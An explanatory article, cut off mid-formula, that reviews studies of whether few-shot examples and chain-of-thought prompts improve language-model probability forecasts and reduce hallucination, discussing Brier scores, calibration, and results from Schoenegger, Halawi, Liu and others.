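# Do few-shot examples and chain-of-thought prompts improve language-model forecasts and reduce hallucination?

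## What are few-shot examples, chain-of-thought prompts, forecasts and hallucinations?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to follow the text it already has. A user steers it with a prompt, the text that comes before the answer. The wording of a prompt can change the answer, and two very common pieces of advice on writing one are to include a few solved examples of the task, which makes a few-shot prompt, and to have the model write out intermediate reasoning before it answers, which makes a chain-of-thought prompt. People often recommend both for estimating how likely a future event is and for answering factual questions without making things up.

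### One question, four prompts

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions about events in late 2024. One question was "Will four SpaceX Starship launches successfully reach outer space in 2024?" Here it is in four versions, with invented examples.

| Prompt | What the user types |
|---|---|
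| Zero-shot | Will four SpaceX Starship launches successfully reach outer space in 2024? Give a probability from 0% to 100%. |
| Few-shot | Will the central bank raise interest rates in March? 15%. Will the mayor win re-election? 60%. Will four SpaceX Starship launches successfully reach outer space in 2024? |
| Zero-shot chain-of-thought | Will four SpaceX Starship launches successfully reach outer space in 2024? Reason step by step, then give a probability from 0% to 100%. |
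| Few-shot chain-of-thought | Will the central bank raise interest rates in March? It did so at 2 of its last 20 meetings, and inflation is now a little above target, so somewhat more than 10%: 15%. Will the mayor win re-election? Sitting mayors here win about 7 times in 10, but this one trails slightly in the polls: 60%. Will four SpaceX Starship launches successfully reach outer space in 2024? |

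In an experiment the plain version usually serves as the control prompt, against which researchers compare the others.

The order of reasoning and answer in an example matters. The few-shot prompt that Schoenegger and colleagues used first gives a 65% chance that India will be the main source of world economic growth in 2026, then gives reasons, including China's property slump and India's young workforce. A model that copies this pattern also writes its number first, so the reasons it writes afterwards can't affect the number. The prompt therefore counts as few-shot rather than few-shot chain-of-thought, even though it contains reasoning.

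### Where the techniques came from

Few-shot prompts became famous with GPT-3, the OpenAI model introduced in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). Researchers had usually adapted a model to a new task by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on thousands of labelled examples. Brown and colleagues instead put the examples, typically 10 to 100, in the prompt and did not change the model's weights. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 answered 64.3% of questions correctly with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several. The examples were other questions with their answers, so the gain of about seven points presumably came from better use of what the model had already learned in training. Brown and colleagues left open whether a model really learns a task from the examples or only recognises one it has seen before.

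Few-shot prompts did badly on problems that take several steps. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022) improved the results by putting a worked solution before the answer in each example. In their best-known example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The model then gets a new problem, in which a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example gave only the answer. After an example that also showed the working, it wrote out the subtraction and addition and correctly answered 9. Eight worked examples more than doubled the largest models' scores on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems. The gains were small or negative on single-step problems and minimal on CSQA, a test of common sense. Models much below 100 billion parameters did not improve, and wrote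 fluent but illogical reasoning.

Wei and colleagues also tested why the reasoning helped. They had the model print a row of dots in place of the reasoning, to see whether extra output alone would help, and the score was about the same as without reasoning. Then they moved the reasoning to after the answer, as in the India example above, and the score was again no better than the baseline. If the reasoning had only helped the model recall what it learned in training, it should have helped in that position too, so the benefit seems to depend on the answer building on steps the model has already written.

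A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that a model could do much of this without examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, then had the model extract a final answer from its reasoning in a second pass. One version of GPT-3 solved 10.4% of GSM8K problems with the plain prompt, 15.6% with eight examples that gave only answers, 40.7% with the added sentence and no examples, and 48.7% with eight examples that included reasoning. Most of the gain came from the reasoning rather than the examples.

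The same experiments gave early evidence that a poor control prompt can exaggerate an instruction's benefit. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require combining several facts, accuracy was 12.7% with the plain prompt and 54.8% with the instruction. Nearly all of that difference came from the wording of the plain prompt, which scored 54.3% without any reasoning when Kojima and colleagues ended it with "The answer is" instead of a phrase tailored to the answer format. On CommonsenseQA (the same test as CSQA), the instruction lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

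*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) later found the same division on a larger scale, across 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Chain-of-thought prompts added an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with these prompts and 56.1 without them. Sprague and colleagues did not count this difference as an improvement, since the reasoning also uses more computation. On MMLU, a broad exam in many subjects, up to 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in their text or in the model's output.

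All of these comparisons assume that a model answers immediately unless it is prompted to reason, which is no longer true of many models. Many current models write out steps unasked, and developers train reasoning models to produce a long chain of thought, often hidden from the user. In *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested three fairly small models on GSM8K. Mathstral, a model tuned for mathematics, scored 83.8% when given only the problem and at most 74.2% when also given worked examples from the dataset. Pushkin and colleagues suspect that matching the examples' style and format distracts the model from the problem. Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, still benefited from the step-by-step instruction, improving from 67.3% to 81.4%. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that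 asking reasoning models for steps brought only marginal benefits and took 20% to 80% more time. A plain prompt is therefore a different control now than it was in 2022, because the model may produce a chain of thought anyway.

### Scoring a forecast

The forecasts in question here are mostly probabilities for events that either happen or don't. The usual measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes:

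$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability given for event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores $(0.7-1)^2 = 0.09$ if the event happens and $(0.7-0)^2 = 0.49$ if it doesn't. Someone who forecasts 50% for every event always scores 0.25, so 0.25 is a useful baseline for a forecaster with no information. The four models in the first experiment by Schoenegger and colleagues had average scores between 0.208 and 0.227.

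The squaring has a purpose. Suppose an event's true chance is $q$ and the forecaster states $p$. The expected score is then

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The forecaster has no control over the second term, and the first is zero only when $p = q$, so forecasters do best by stating their honest probability. If the true chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of 0.21, compared with 0.25 for one who says 50% and 0.30 for one who says 100%. A single outcome is very weak evidence of forecasting skill, because even a perfect forecaster who says 70% will score 0.49 three times in ten. Researchers therefore need many questions before a difference in score between two prompts is meaningful.

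Calibration is a narrower property. A forecaster is well calibrated if events given 70% happen about 70% of the time, events given 20% about 20% of the time, and so on. The standard summary is expected calibration error, which Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, use for language-model forecasters. The method is to sort forecasts into bins by stated probability, take the gap in each bin between the average stated probability and the observed frequency, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of forecasts. With 40 invented forecasts:

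| Stated probability | Forecasts | Events that happened | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 2 | 20% | 0 points |
| 60% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 10 points |
| 90% | 20 | 14 | 70% | 20 points |

The expected calibration error is $\frac{10}{40}(0) + \frac{10}{40}(0.10) + \frac{20}{40}(0.20) = 0.125$. This forecaster is well calibrated at low probabilities and overconfident at high ones.

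A forecaster can be well calibrated without being useful. Of the 40 events in the table, 21 happened, or 52.5%. Someone who had said 52.5% every time would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of about 0.249. The overconfident forecaster in the table has a better Brier score, 0.230, because those forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. Sarfati and colleagues point out that training that rewards a model only for right answers treats a confident error and a cautious guess alike, so the model's calibration can get worse while its accuracy improves.

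### Hallucination, and the option of saying nothing

A hallucination is a statement presented as fact that is false or has no support in the model's sources. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

Definitions of hallucination vary a bit. Kalai and colleagues use the word for plausible falsehoods, which they treat as one kind of error among others. They note that another common definition covers anything not grounded in the training data or the prompt. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a related distinction between factuality errors, which conflict with what is known about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the text or instructions in the prompt. A summary that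 contradicts the article it summarises is unfaithful even if the contradicting sentence is true.

When a factual question has a single right answer, a model can answer correctly, answer wrongly, or abstain. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong and abstained on 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong and abstained on 52%. The newer model hallucinated far less but also answered slightly fewer questions correctly, so the improvement came from abstaining more often, not from knowing more. Among only the questions each model attempted, the share of wrong answers fell much less, from about 76% to 54%.

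A prompt that "reduces hallucination" only by making the model abstain more may help users of a medical reference tool, but it doesn't help someone who wants more questions answered. If an experiment reports only the share of correct answers, readers can't tell whether the model answered the remaining questions wrongly or abstained. This measure also favours guessing, because a random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of being right, while "I don't know" always scores zero.

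Solved examples and requests for reasoning also have limits, because a model cannot work out an arbitrary fact, such as a stranger's birthday, by thinking step by step. Kalai and colleagues prove, under idealised assumptions, that after its first stage of training a model should hallucinate on at least about the fraction of arbitrary facts that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A prompt can still help the model recall a fact it has partly learned, or make it more likely to abstain. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* gives some reason to hope for the second effect. It reports that the company's early reasoning models, o1-mini and o1-preview, left more questions unanswered than comparable ordinary models did, perhaps because reasoning helped them identify gaps in their knowledge.

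A forecast that turns out wrong differs from a hallucination. If a model gives the Starship launches a 70% probability and they don't happen, the forecast was not a false statement. It expressed uncertainty about something nobody could yet look up, and should be judged together with many other such forecasts. Even a flat "yes, this will happen" is best treated as a forecast of 100%, with a Brier score of 1 if it fails. A forecaster also has less need to abstain, since a probability near 50% already expresses ignorance. The text around the number can still contain hallucinations. If the model supports its 70% by citing a launch that never took place, that claim is a hallucination even if the forecast comes true.

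### Why arithmetic is a poor guide

The advice therefore contains two claims. The first is that solved examples or step-by-step reasoning give a model a lower Brier score than a plain prompt on the same questions. The second is that they reduce the number of false statements, preferably without reducing the number of correct answers.

The early successes support neither very directly. A word problem about apples contains everything needed to solve it, and each step is either right or wrong. Sprague and colleagues call such problems symbolic because they translate naturally into an agreed formal system such as algebra or logic, and they found that chain-of-thought prompts help mostly with carrying out the calculation once the problem is set up. There is no agreed formal system for working out whether a company will go bankrupt by December. The decisive information may be missing, and a chain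 of sensible steps can end at 30% or at 60% depending on how much weight each consideration gets. Solved examples are also less useful for forecasts. A worked sum demonstrates a method that carries over to the next sum, but an answer of "15%" for an interest-rate decision is almost no help with a question about rockets, and might even pull the next forecast towards 15%.

The analogy still has some value, because some forecasting is arithmetic, such as counting how often similar events happened in the past or working out how fast a trend must move to cross a threshold by a given date. Sprague and colleagues also list a few tasks outside mathematics and logic where chain-of-thought prompts did help. One is getting a model to state how confident it is in its answers, which is close to what a forecaster does.

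## Do these prompts make forecasts of real events more accurate?

Step-by-step reasoning seems to improve forecasts slightly at best, and solved examples did not improve them in the main test. That test is by Schoenegger and colleagues, who ran two studies on the same 100 questions. In Study 1, they compared 37 altered prompts with a plain control prompt on four models. In Study 2, they combined the more successful prompts into longer ones, included others from earlier research, and added two reasoning models.

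### How Study 1 compared the prompts

The questions came from *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark whose questions are issued before their answers are known. Some came from forecasting platforms and betting markets (e.g. "Will X declare bankruptcy in 2024?"), and others from data series (e.g. whether a French airport would be warmer on 15 December than on 8 December). All of them resolved in December 2024. The training data of the four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B) ended in July 2024 or earlier, so it couldn't have included the answers. The models also got no news articles, so they had only the question and what they had learned in training.

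The control prompt asked for a probability between 0% and 100% in the format "Forecast: X%". The chain-of-thought prompt also told the model to approach the question step by step and explain its reasoning. Other prompts asked for historical frequencies, staged a debate, or offered a tip for a good forecast. Schoenegger and colleagues set the models to vary their output as little as possible and took one forecast per model, prompt and question. They lost 419 of the 15,200 planned forecasts because a model refused to answer, and 38% of those refusals were responses to a prompt that invited the model to abstain.

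They then subtracted the control prompt's Brier score from the altered prompt's score on the same question with the same model:

$$D_{qmk} = (p_{qmk}-o_q)^2 - (p_{qm0}-o_q)^2$$

Here $q$ is the question, $m$ is the model and $k$ is the prompt, where $k = 0$ is the control. Suppose a model gives X a 20% chance of bankruptcy under the control prompt and 10% when it reasons first. X did not go bankrupt, so the scores are 0.04 and 0.01, and the difference is −0.03. A negative difference means the forecast was more accurate with the altered prompt.

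Pairing the scores like this removes a lot of noise, because some questions are much harder than others. A single model's scores typically had a standard deviation of about 0.16, so the difference between two unrelated scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.22. The paired differences for the chain-of-thought prompt had a standard deviation of 0.128.

The main analysis, which Schoenegger and colleagues had registered publicly before running the study, was a linear mixed-effects model:

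$$D_{qmk} = \beta_k + u_q + v_m + \varepsilon_{qmk}$$

The quantity of interest is $\beta_k$, the average effect of prompt $k$. The term $u_q$ is the effect specific to question $q$, $v_m$ is the effect specific to language model $m$, and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining noise. The question term matters because when one model gets a question badly wrong, the others often do too, so four forecasts on one question provide less information than four forecasts on different questions.

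If none of the 37 prompts had any effect, about two would still pass the usual 5% test by chance. Schoenegger and colleagues accounted for this with the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. It starts from each prompt's p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the prompt has no effect. The correction sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its rank. If a result is larger than any further down the list, the correction lowers it to the smallest of those. A prompt passes if its corrected value is below 0.05.

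### What Study 1 found

These are the most informative rows. The mixed-effects estimate comes from the main analysis, and $z$ is that estimate divided by its standard error. The simple average is the mean paired difference from a second, cruder analysis by Schoenegger and colleagues.

| Prompt | What it asks for | Mixed-effects estimate | $z$ | Simple average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency-Based Reasoning | In how many of 100 similar cases would this happen? | −0.014 | −2.56 | −0.019 |
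| Base Rate First | Start from the historical frequency, then adjust | −0.011 | −2.07 | −0.016 |
| Chain of Thought | Reason step by step | −0.011 | −2.04 | −0.016 |
| Step-Back | State a general principle first | −0.011 | −1.97 | −0.015 |
| Echo | Repeat the question first | −0.006 | −1.12 | −0.011 |
| Deep Breath | Take a deep breath | −0.005 | −0.88 | −0.009 |
| Few-Shot | Follow three example forecasts | +0.007 | +1.36 | +0.003 |
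| Bayesian Reasoning | Start with a prior and update it repeatedly | +0.030 | +5.44 | +0.025 |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select | Write five answers and pick the best | +0.033 | +6.12 | +0.028 |

Dividing an estimate by its $z$ gives its standard error, and 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate gives a rough 95% interval. For the chain-of-thought prompt, the standard error is about 0.0054 and the interval runs from −0.022 to just below zero. For the few-shot prompt, the interval runs from about −0.003 to +0.017. The true intervals are probably somewhat wider, because the simple average implies a standard error of 0.0065 for chain-of-thought, and allowing for shared questions should normally increase that figure.

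A gain of 0.011 is about 5% of the models' average Brier score of roughly 0.216. A forecaster who is always 15 percentage points away from an event's true probability would have to get within about 11 points to improve that much. That would be worthwhile, since the instruction adds one sentence to the prompt and some extra output. But the interval also includes gains too small to notice, and it isn't adjusted for the other 36 prompts tested in the study.

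After the correction, the chain-of-thought prompt's effect is no longer statistically significant. The published table seems to apply the correction twice, however. A $z$ of −2.04 corresponds to an uncorrected p-value of about 0.041, but the column headed "p-value" gives 0.253. That column seems to be corrected already, since 0.041 is the sixth smallest of the 37 p-values and 0.041 × 37/6 is 0.253. The next column, "Adj. p", gives 0.774, which is the result of applying the same correction again. The main table of Study 2 has the same problem.

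The mistake doesn't change the conclusion. When the p-values are corrected only once, Bayesian Reasoning and Propose-Evaluate-Select are still the only prompts that differ significantly from the control, and both made the forecasts worse. The mistake does affect the remark under the table that these two were also the only significant prompts before adjustment. On uncorrected p-values, the first four prompts in the table above all beat the control at the 5% level. A prompt that warned against favouring round numbers did worse than the control.

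The cruder analysis gave results more favorable to the prompts. It used t-tests, which treat all of the roughly 390 paired differences for a prompt as independent. Frequency-Based Reasoning, Base Rate First and Step-Back remained significantly better than the control after correction. Chain-of-thought did not, as its p-value rose from 0.015 to 0.086. Its average gain was the same as Base Rate First's, but its effect varied more from question to question. Few-shot was far from significant, with a p-value of 0.64.

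Every estimate also depends on the same set of control forecasts. If the control prompt happened to do badly on these 100 questions, all the other prompts would look good by comparison. There is some sign of this in the simple averages, where 25 of the 37 prompts beat the control, including some with no obvious way to improve a model's judgement. The prompt to repeat the question scored 0.011 better than the control, and the prompt to take a deep breath scored 0.009 better. Chain-of-thought beat the question-repeating prompt by only 0.005 in both analyses, so perhaps half of its apparent advantage has nothing to do with reasoning.

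### The kind of reasoning matters

Many of the other prompts in Study 1 also made the models reason before answering. Asking the model to break the question into parts and estimate each one (a Fermi estimate) changed the score by +0.008. Splitting the forecast into separate time periods changed it by −0.008, and having the model explain its reasoning and then look for errors in it changed it by −0.004. None of these differences was significant. The two clearly harmful prompts required more elaborate reasoning than the plain chain-of-thought prompt. The results therefore don't support a general rule that more written reasoning produces better forecasts.

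The Bayesian Reasoning prompt made forecasts less accurate, which is surprising because textbooks recommend forecasting by updating a prior. The prompt asked the model to start with a prior probability and revise it after each new piece of information. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect that the models imitated Bayesian updating without doing the calculation properly. The set-up may have made this worse, because the models had no new information and could only draw on the same memory that had produced the prior. A model could easily count one consideration several times. The forecasts are consistent with this explanation. They were on average 19.9 percentage points away from 50% under this prompt, compared with 13.4 under the control prompt. More extreme forecasts improve the Brier score only if the model has good grounds for them.

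However, extreme forecasts alone can't explain the harm. Chain-of-thought forecasts were 17.2 points from the middle and Propose-Evaluate-Select forecasts were 17.5, yet chain-of-thought seemed to help slightly while Propose-Evaluate-Select did the most harm. Propose-Evaluate-Select is a prompt to generate five candidate answers, judge each, and select the most promising. The selection step may have been the problem, because forecasters usually do better by averaging several estimates than by choosing one.

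The evidence of a real benefit is strongest for the prompts about historical frequency. They ranked first and second in both analyses (tied with chain-of-thought for second), and they match research on good human forecasters, who tend to start with how often similar things happen. They also specify what the model should reason about, which "step by step" doesn't. However, these prompts and chain-of-thought all lowered the average forecast, from 45.3% under the control to about 43%, and a general shift like that can change the score without improving judgement on any particular question.

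### The few-shot prompt was a weak version of the idea

The few-shot result comes from a single prompt with three examples. Their questions are whether India will be the main source of world economic growth in 2026, whether major American grocery chains will stock lab-grown meat by 2026, and whether a non-English show will be the most watched streaming series of 2026. The answer to the second question begins "I'm at 40% on this one" and mentions slow regulation, the difficulty of scaling up production, and reluctant consumers.

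Each example gives the probability before the reasons. Wei and colleagues found no benefit from that order in arithmetic, and there is no obvious reason to expect it to help more in forecasting.

The examples also have no known outcomes. The few-shot prompts that made GPT-3 famous paired each example question with its correct answer. Schoenegger and colleagues wrote their forecasts before 2026, so the model could not learn whether 65% was a good answer to the question about India. It could pick up only a tone and a format, and the format was inconsistent, because the instructions asked for "Forecast: X%" while the examples used chatty phrases such as "I'd say 55%".

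The examples also differ from many of the test questions. All three concern broad trends over a year or more, but the test set included one-week changes in temperatures and interest rates. The useful way to forecast those changes is to consider how such series normally move. None of the examples uses a historical frequency, the approach that did best elsewhere in the same study.

Forecasts were slightly further from 50% under the few-shot prompt than under the control (15.4 points compared with 13.4), so the three example probabilities (65%, 40% and 55%) did not pull forecasts towards the middle overall. The average forecast rose from 45.3% to 47.2%, towards the examples' average of 53%. This might be anchoring, but a change that small could have other causes.

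The estimate of +0.007 is therefore evidence against adding a few casual opinions about the future to a prompt. It provides little information about examples with known outcomes, examples chosen to resemble the question, or examples that work through the evidence before giving a number.

### Combining the prompts did not help

In Study 2, Schoenegger and colleagues looked for larger effects by combining the nine prompts that had looked best in the cruder analysis into pairs or larger groups. They added prompts written by OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt tools, and several from published forecasting research. They compared these 18 prompts with the same control on the original four models plus o1 and o1-mini, two early reasoning models from OpenAI.

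| Prompt | Mixed-effects estimate | $z$ |
|---|---|---|
| All prompts drawn from research on human forecasters | −0.009 | −1.65 |
| Frequency-Based Reasoning + Chain of Thought | −0.008 | −1.44 |
| Chain of Thought + Deep Breath | −0.006 | −1.14 |
| OpenAI's prompt generator | −0.003 | −0.57 |
| Echo + Chain of Thought | 0.000 | 0.02 |
| Base Rate First + Chain of Thought | 0.000 | 0.07 |
| Conditional odds prompt | +0.023 | +4.17 |

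No prompt significantly improved the forecasts. In the t-tests six beat the control before correction, and none did after it.

The most informative result is for Base Rate First combined with Chain of Thought. Each prompt gained 0.011 in Study 1, but together they gained nothing in Study 2. Study 2 used the same 100 questions, which should have favored the combinations because their component prompts were selected for doing well on those questions. If the gains in Study 1 had been solid, at least some of them should have persisted. Two useful instructions might still interfere with each other, or the prompts might help ordinary models but not the two reasoning models added to the average. Schoenegger and colleagues report that effects in the reasoning models were largely identical, which is evidence against the second explanation.

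Experienced human forecasters wrote the one prompt that clearly made forecasts less accurate. It has the model estimate the odds of an event, list two or three related statements that would make the event more or less likely if true, estimate the odds again under each statement, and then give one overall judgement. Like the Bayesian prompt, it requires the model to revise a probability several times with no new evidence. A procedure that helps a skilled person think evidently doesn't always work as an instruction to a model, at least for models of this generation.

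### Earlier results from Halawi and colleagues

Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern a year earlier in *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*. They tested 14 models on 914 questions that had appeared on forecasting platforms since June 2023. They gave each model either a zero-shot prompt or a scratchpad prompt, which has the model write out arguments and weigh them before it answers. To avoid judging either type by one poor wording, they tried several wordings on a separate set of questions and kept the best of each.

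| Model | Zero-shot Brier score | Scratchpad Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 0.208 | 0.209 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.220 | 0.215 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.243 | 0.230 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.226 | 0.268 |

The strongest model scored the same with or without the scratchpad. Gemini Pro seemed to benefit from it, but Llama 2 13B did so much worse with it that a constant forecast of 50% would have scored better. The combined forecasts of the people on those platforms scored 0.149, and neither kind of prompt brought any model close to that.

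Halawi and colleagues then built a full forecasting system, testing 15 scratchpad prompts and keeping the three best. The best one had the model rephrase the question, argue both sides, weigh the arguments, check its first estimate for overconfidence, and compare it with historical frequencies. With these prompts and no other help, the system scored 0.206, against 0.208 for the best model with a simple prompt, a gain that Halawi and colleagues call fairly minor. Giving the system relevant news articles improved the score to 0.186, and further training on good forecasts improved it to 0.179. On these figures, adding news improved the score about ten times as much as using better prompts.

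That makes sense because reasoning can only help a model use information it already has. It can't supply a missing fact, such as that a company missed a debt payment last week. The 100-question studies withheld news, so the models had little information to reason about. Chain-of-thought might be more useful when the prompt includes a dozen conflicting articles, but the experiments by Schoenegger and colleagues can't settle whether it is.

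In Study 2, Schoenegger and colleagues reused Halawi's scratchpad and zero-shot prompts with small changes. The scratchpad scored 0.003 worse than their control prompt and the zero-shot prompt 0.006 worse, but neither difference was significant. The control prompt didn't rule out written reasoning, so a model could in principle reason without being asked, which would weaken the comparison with chain-of-thought. However, the zero-shot prompt allowed only the number as output and still did only slightly worse than the control, so a large hidden benefit from reasoning under the control prompt seems unlikely.

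### A more recent test

*CHAIN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a forecasting method that organises news into a network of causes and effects. The paper compares this method with simpler ones, including a direct request for a probability and a chain-of-thought prompt. Comparing those two baselines with each other provides a useful replication, with eight sets of 128 questions, three models, and results averaged over three runs. The following differences are the chain-of-thought prompt's Brier score minus the direct prompt's, so negative numbers again favour reasoning.

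| Question set | GPT-4o-mini | Gemini 2.0 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Futures (AI industry) | −0.054 | +0.001 | +0.005 |
| Metaculus | −0.052 | −0.036 | −0.078 |
| Polymarket | +0.017 | −0.021 | −0.001 |
| Future-as-Label (mixed topics) | −0.002 | −0.049 | −0.022 |
| Clinical trial outcomes | −0.007 | +0.008 | −0.008 |
| FOReCAst (mixed topics) | +0.014 | +0.020 | +0.003 |
| Golf tournaments | −0.021 | +0.036 | +0.031 |
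| KalshiBench (betting market) | −0.011 | −0.009 | +0.002 |
| Average | −0.015 | −0.006 | −0.009 |

The average over all 24 comparisons is −0.010, almost exactly what Schoenegger and colleagues estimated for chain-of-thought in Study 1. The two estimates come from different questions and mostly different models, so their agreement is some reason to think the small gain is real.

But reasoning improved the score in only 14 of the 24 comparisons and worsened it in 10. About 70% of the total gain came from the Metaculus questions, and without them the average change shrinks to −0.003. On the golf questions, reasoning made two of the three models, Gemini and DeepSeek, considerably worse. With 128 questions, chance alone could easily move a result by 0.02, so most of the individual comparisons mean little, but the Metaculus gains and these two golf losses are larger than that.

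Liu and colleagues divide the question sets into two groups of four. The first group supplied the news for their own system, and the second tested whether the system worked on questions from elsewhere. Chain-of-thought helped all three models on average in the first group, by 0.023 to 0.026. In the second group it helped GPT-4o-mini by 0.006 and hurt Gemini by 0.014 and DeepSeek by 0.007. The two baselines compared here used no news from either group, so the difference must come from the questions themselves or from chance, rather than from a failure of reasoning on unfamiliar material.

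Calibration changed along with the scores. In the first group of questions, expected calibration error fell for every model when it wrote out its reasoning, for example from 18.7 to 14.4 percentage points for Gemini. In the second group, it rose from about 14 to more than 16 points for both Gemini and DeepSeek, and both models favored the correct outcome on a smaller share of questions.

GPT-4o-mini's forecasts were also poor to begin with. It averaged 0.267 over the eight sets with the direct prompt and 0.253 with chain-of-thought, both worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. Bad forecasts are easier to improve than good ones, and the gain may not carry over to a stronger model. The three models Liu and colleagues tested date from 2024 and early 2025, although the paper was published in September 2026 and they used the much newer GPT-6 Astra to edit its text.

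### No test of worked examples with reasoning first

People usually advise both showing the model a few examples and having it reason. Kojima and colleagues tested school arithmetic with and without examples, and with and without reasoning. Of these four combinations, examples that included reasoning worked best. For forecasts, Study 1 has results for only three of the four.

| | No examples | Three examples |
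|---|---|---|
| Probability first | 0 (control) | +0.007 |
| Reasoning first | −0.011 | not tested |

The two effects may not add up, so their sum, −0.004, is only a guess for the empty cell. Examples that show how to reason might help more than an instruction to reason, because they can demonstrate a particular method, such as finding a historical frequency and adjusting it. They might help less if the model copies details that suit the example but not the question.

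Study 2 also lacks a few-shot test. The closest it comes is the prompt from OpenAI's generator, which lists three steps of analysis and then gives one example, where the model is asked whether it will rain in New York tomorrow and answers "Forecast: 40%". The example skips those steps. That prompt scored 0.003 better than the control, which is well within the range of chance. Liu and colleagues included no few-shot baseline either.

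The closest evidence comes from training. Halawi and colleagues had models write 73,632 forecasts with reasoning, kept the 13,253 that met their standards, and trained GPT-4 further on 6,000 of them, each with the reasoning before the probability. Using the further-trained model improved their full system's score from 0.186 to 0.179. Some of that gain may come from averaging the forecasts of two different models, and training on thousands of examples can teach a model things that three examples in a prompt cannot. Still, the result suggests that models can learn something about forecasting from worked reasoning.

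Good examples of forecasts are hard to write because a single outcome doesn't show what the right forecast was. If it rained in New York, the best forecast the day before could still have been a 40% chance of rain. An author who picks examples in which the forecast came close to the outcome will mostly pick bold forecasts that happened to be right, and may teach the model to be overconfident. To reduce this risk, Halawi and colleagues kept only forecasts that scored better than the human crowd's, discarded any that differed from the crowd's by more than 15 percentage points, and averaged the rest with the crowd's before using them.

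Researchers could adapt that method to test the combined prompt fairly. They would build the examples from past questions with known outcomes, and write reasoning for each that ends in a probability close to what well-informed people believed at the time. Some of these probabilities would be near 5%, some near 95%, and some near the middle. They would then run all four combinations in the table on the same new questions, ideally with news articles in the prompt and several different sets of three examples, so that one badly chosen set couldn't determine the result.

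## How can a prompt change the score without improving the forecasting?

A prompt can lower a model's Brier score without making it better at forecasting. The prompt might shift all the probabilities towards the more common outcome, score better by chance on a small set of questions, or help the model recall answers from its training data or find them in search results. Any of these can change the score by more than the 0.01 or so by which chain-of-thought prompts seemed to improve it.

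### Shifting every probability

Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*, ran into this problem with PaLM 2, a Google model whose training data ended in July 2022. They took 78 questions from an internal market where Google employees bet play money on future events. They chose questions that were open on 1 August 2022 so that the model and the market would have about the same information. Their scores imply that about 20 of the 78 events happened.

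The basic prompt was a description of the event and a request for a probability. The other methods had the model follow advice meant for human forecasters, such as breaking the event into steps or starting from the frequency of similar events.

| Method | Brier score | On events that happened | On events that didn't | Weighted Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic prompt | 0.1221 | 0.3407 | 0.0503 | 0.1955 |
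| News headlines | 0.1235 | 0.3353 | 0.0546 | 0.1950 |
| Human market | 0.1334 | 0.2592 | 0.0901 | 0.1746 |
| Both sides | 0.1553 | 0.3406 | 0.0914 | 0.2159 |
| Base rates | 0.1562 | 0.4545 | 0.0534 | 0.2540 |
| Crowd of personas | 0.1706 | 0.2176 | 0.1544 | 0.1860 |
| Breakdown | 0.1895 | 0.2378 | 0.1728 | 0.2053 |

On the ordinary Brier score, the basic prompt beat the human market and every more elaborate method. Pratt and colleagues suspected that this reflected a tendency in PaLM 2 to give low probabilities, which score well when most events don't happen, rather than skill. They also suspected that the other methods scored worse because they raised those probabilities. Asking the model to write a rationale before its answer did consistently raise them.

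They also reversed the questions, changing "Candidate A becomes president" to "Candidate A does not become president", and subtracted the new answer from 100%. A consistent forecaster would get the same probability either way. PaLM 2's average probability rose from 25% to 40%, and its Brier score worsened from 0.1221 to 0.1814. The model gave low probabilities to whatever the question described, averaging 25% for an event and 60% for its opposite, which add up to about 86%.

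The shift explains only part of that damage, though. Any Brier score is the sum of two terms:

$$BS = (\bar{p} - \bar{o})^2 + \mathrm{Var}(p - o)$$

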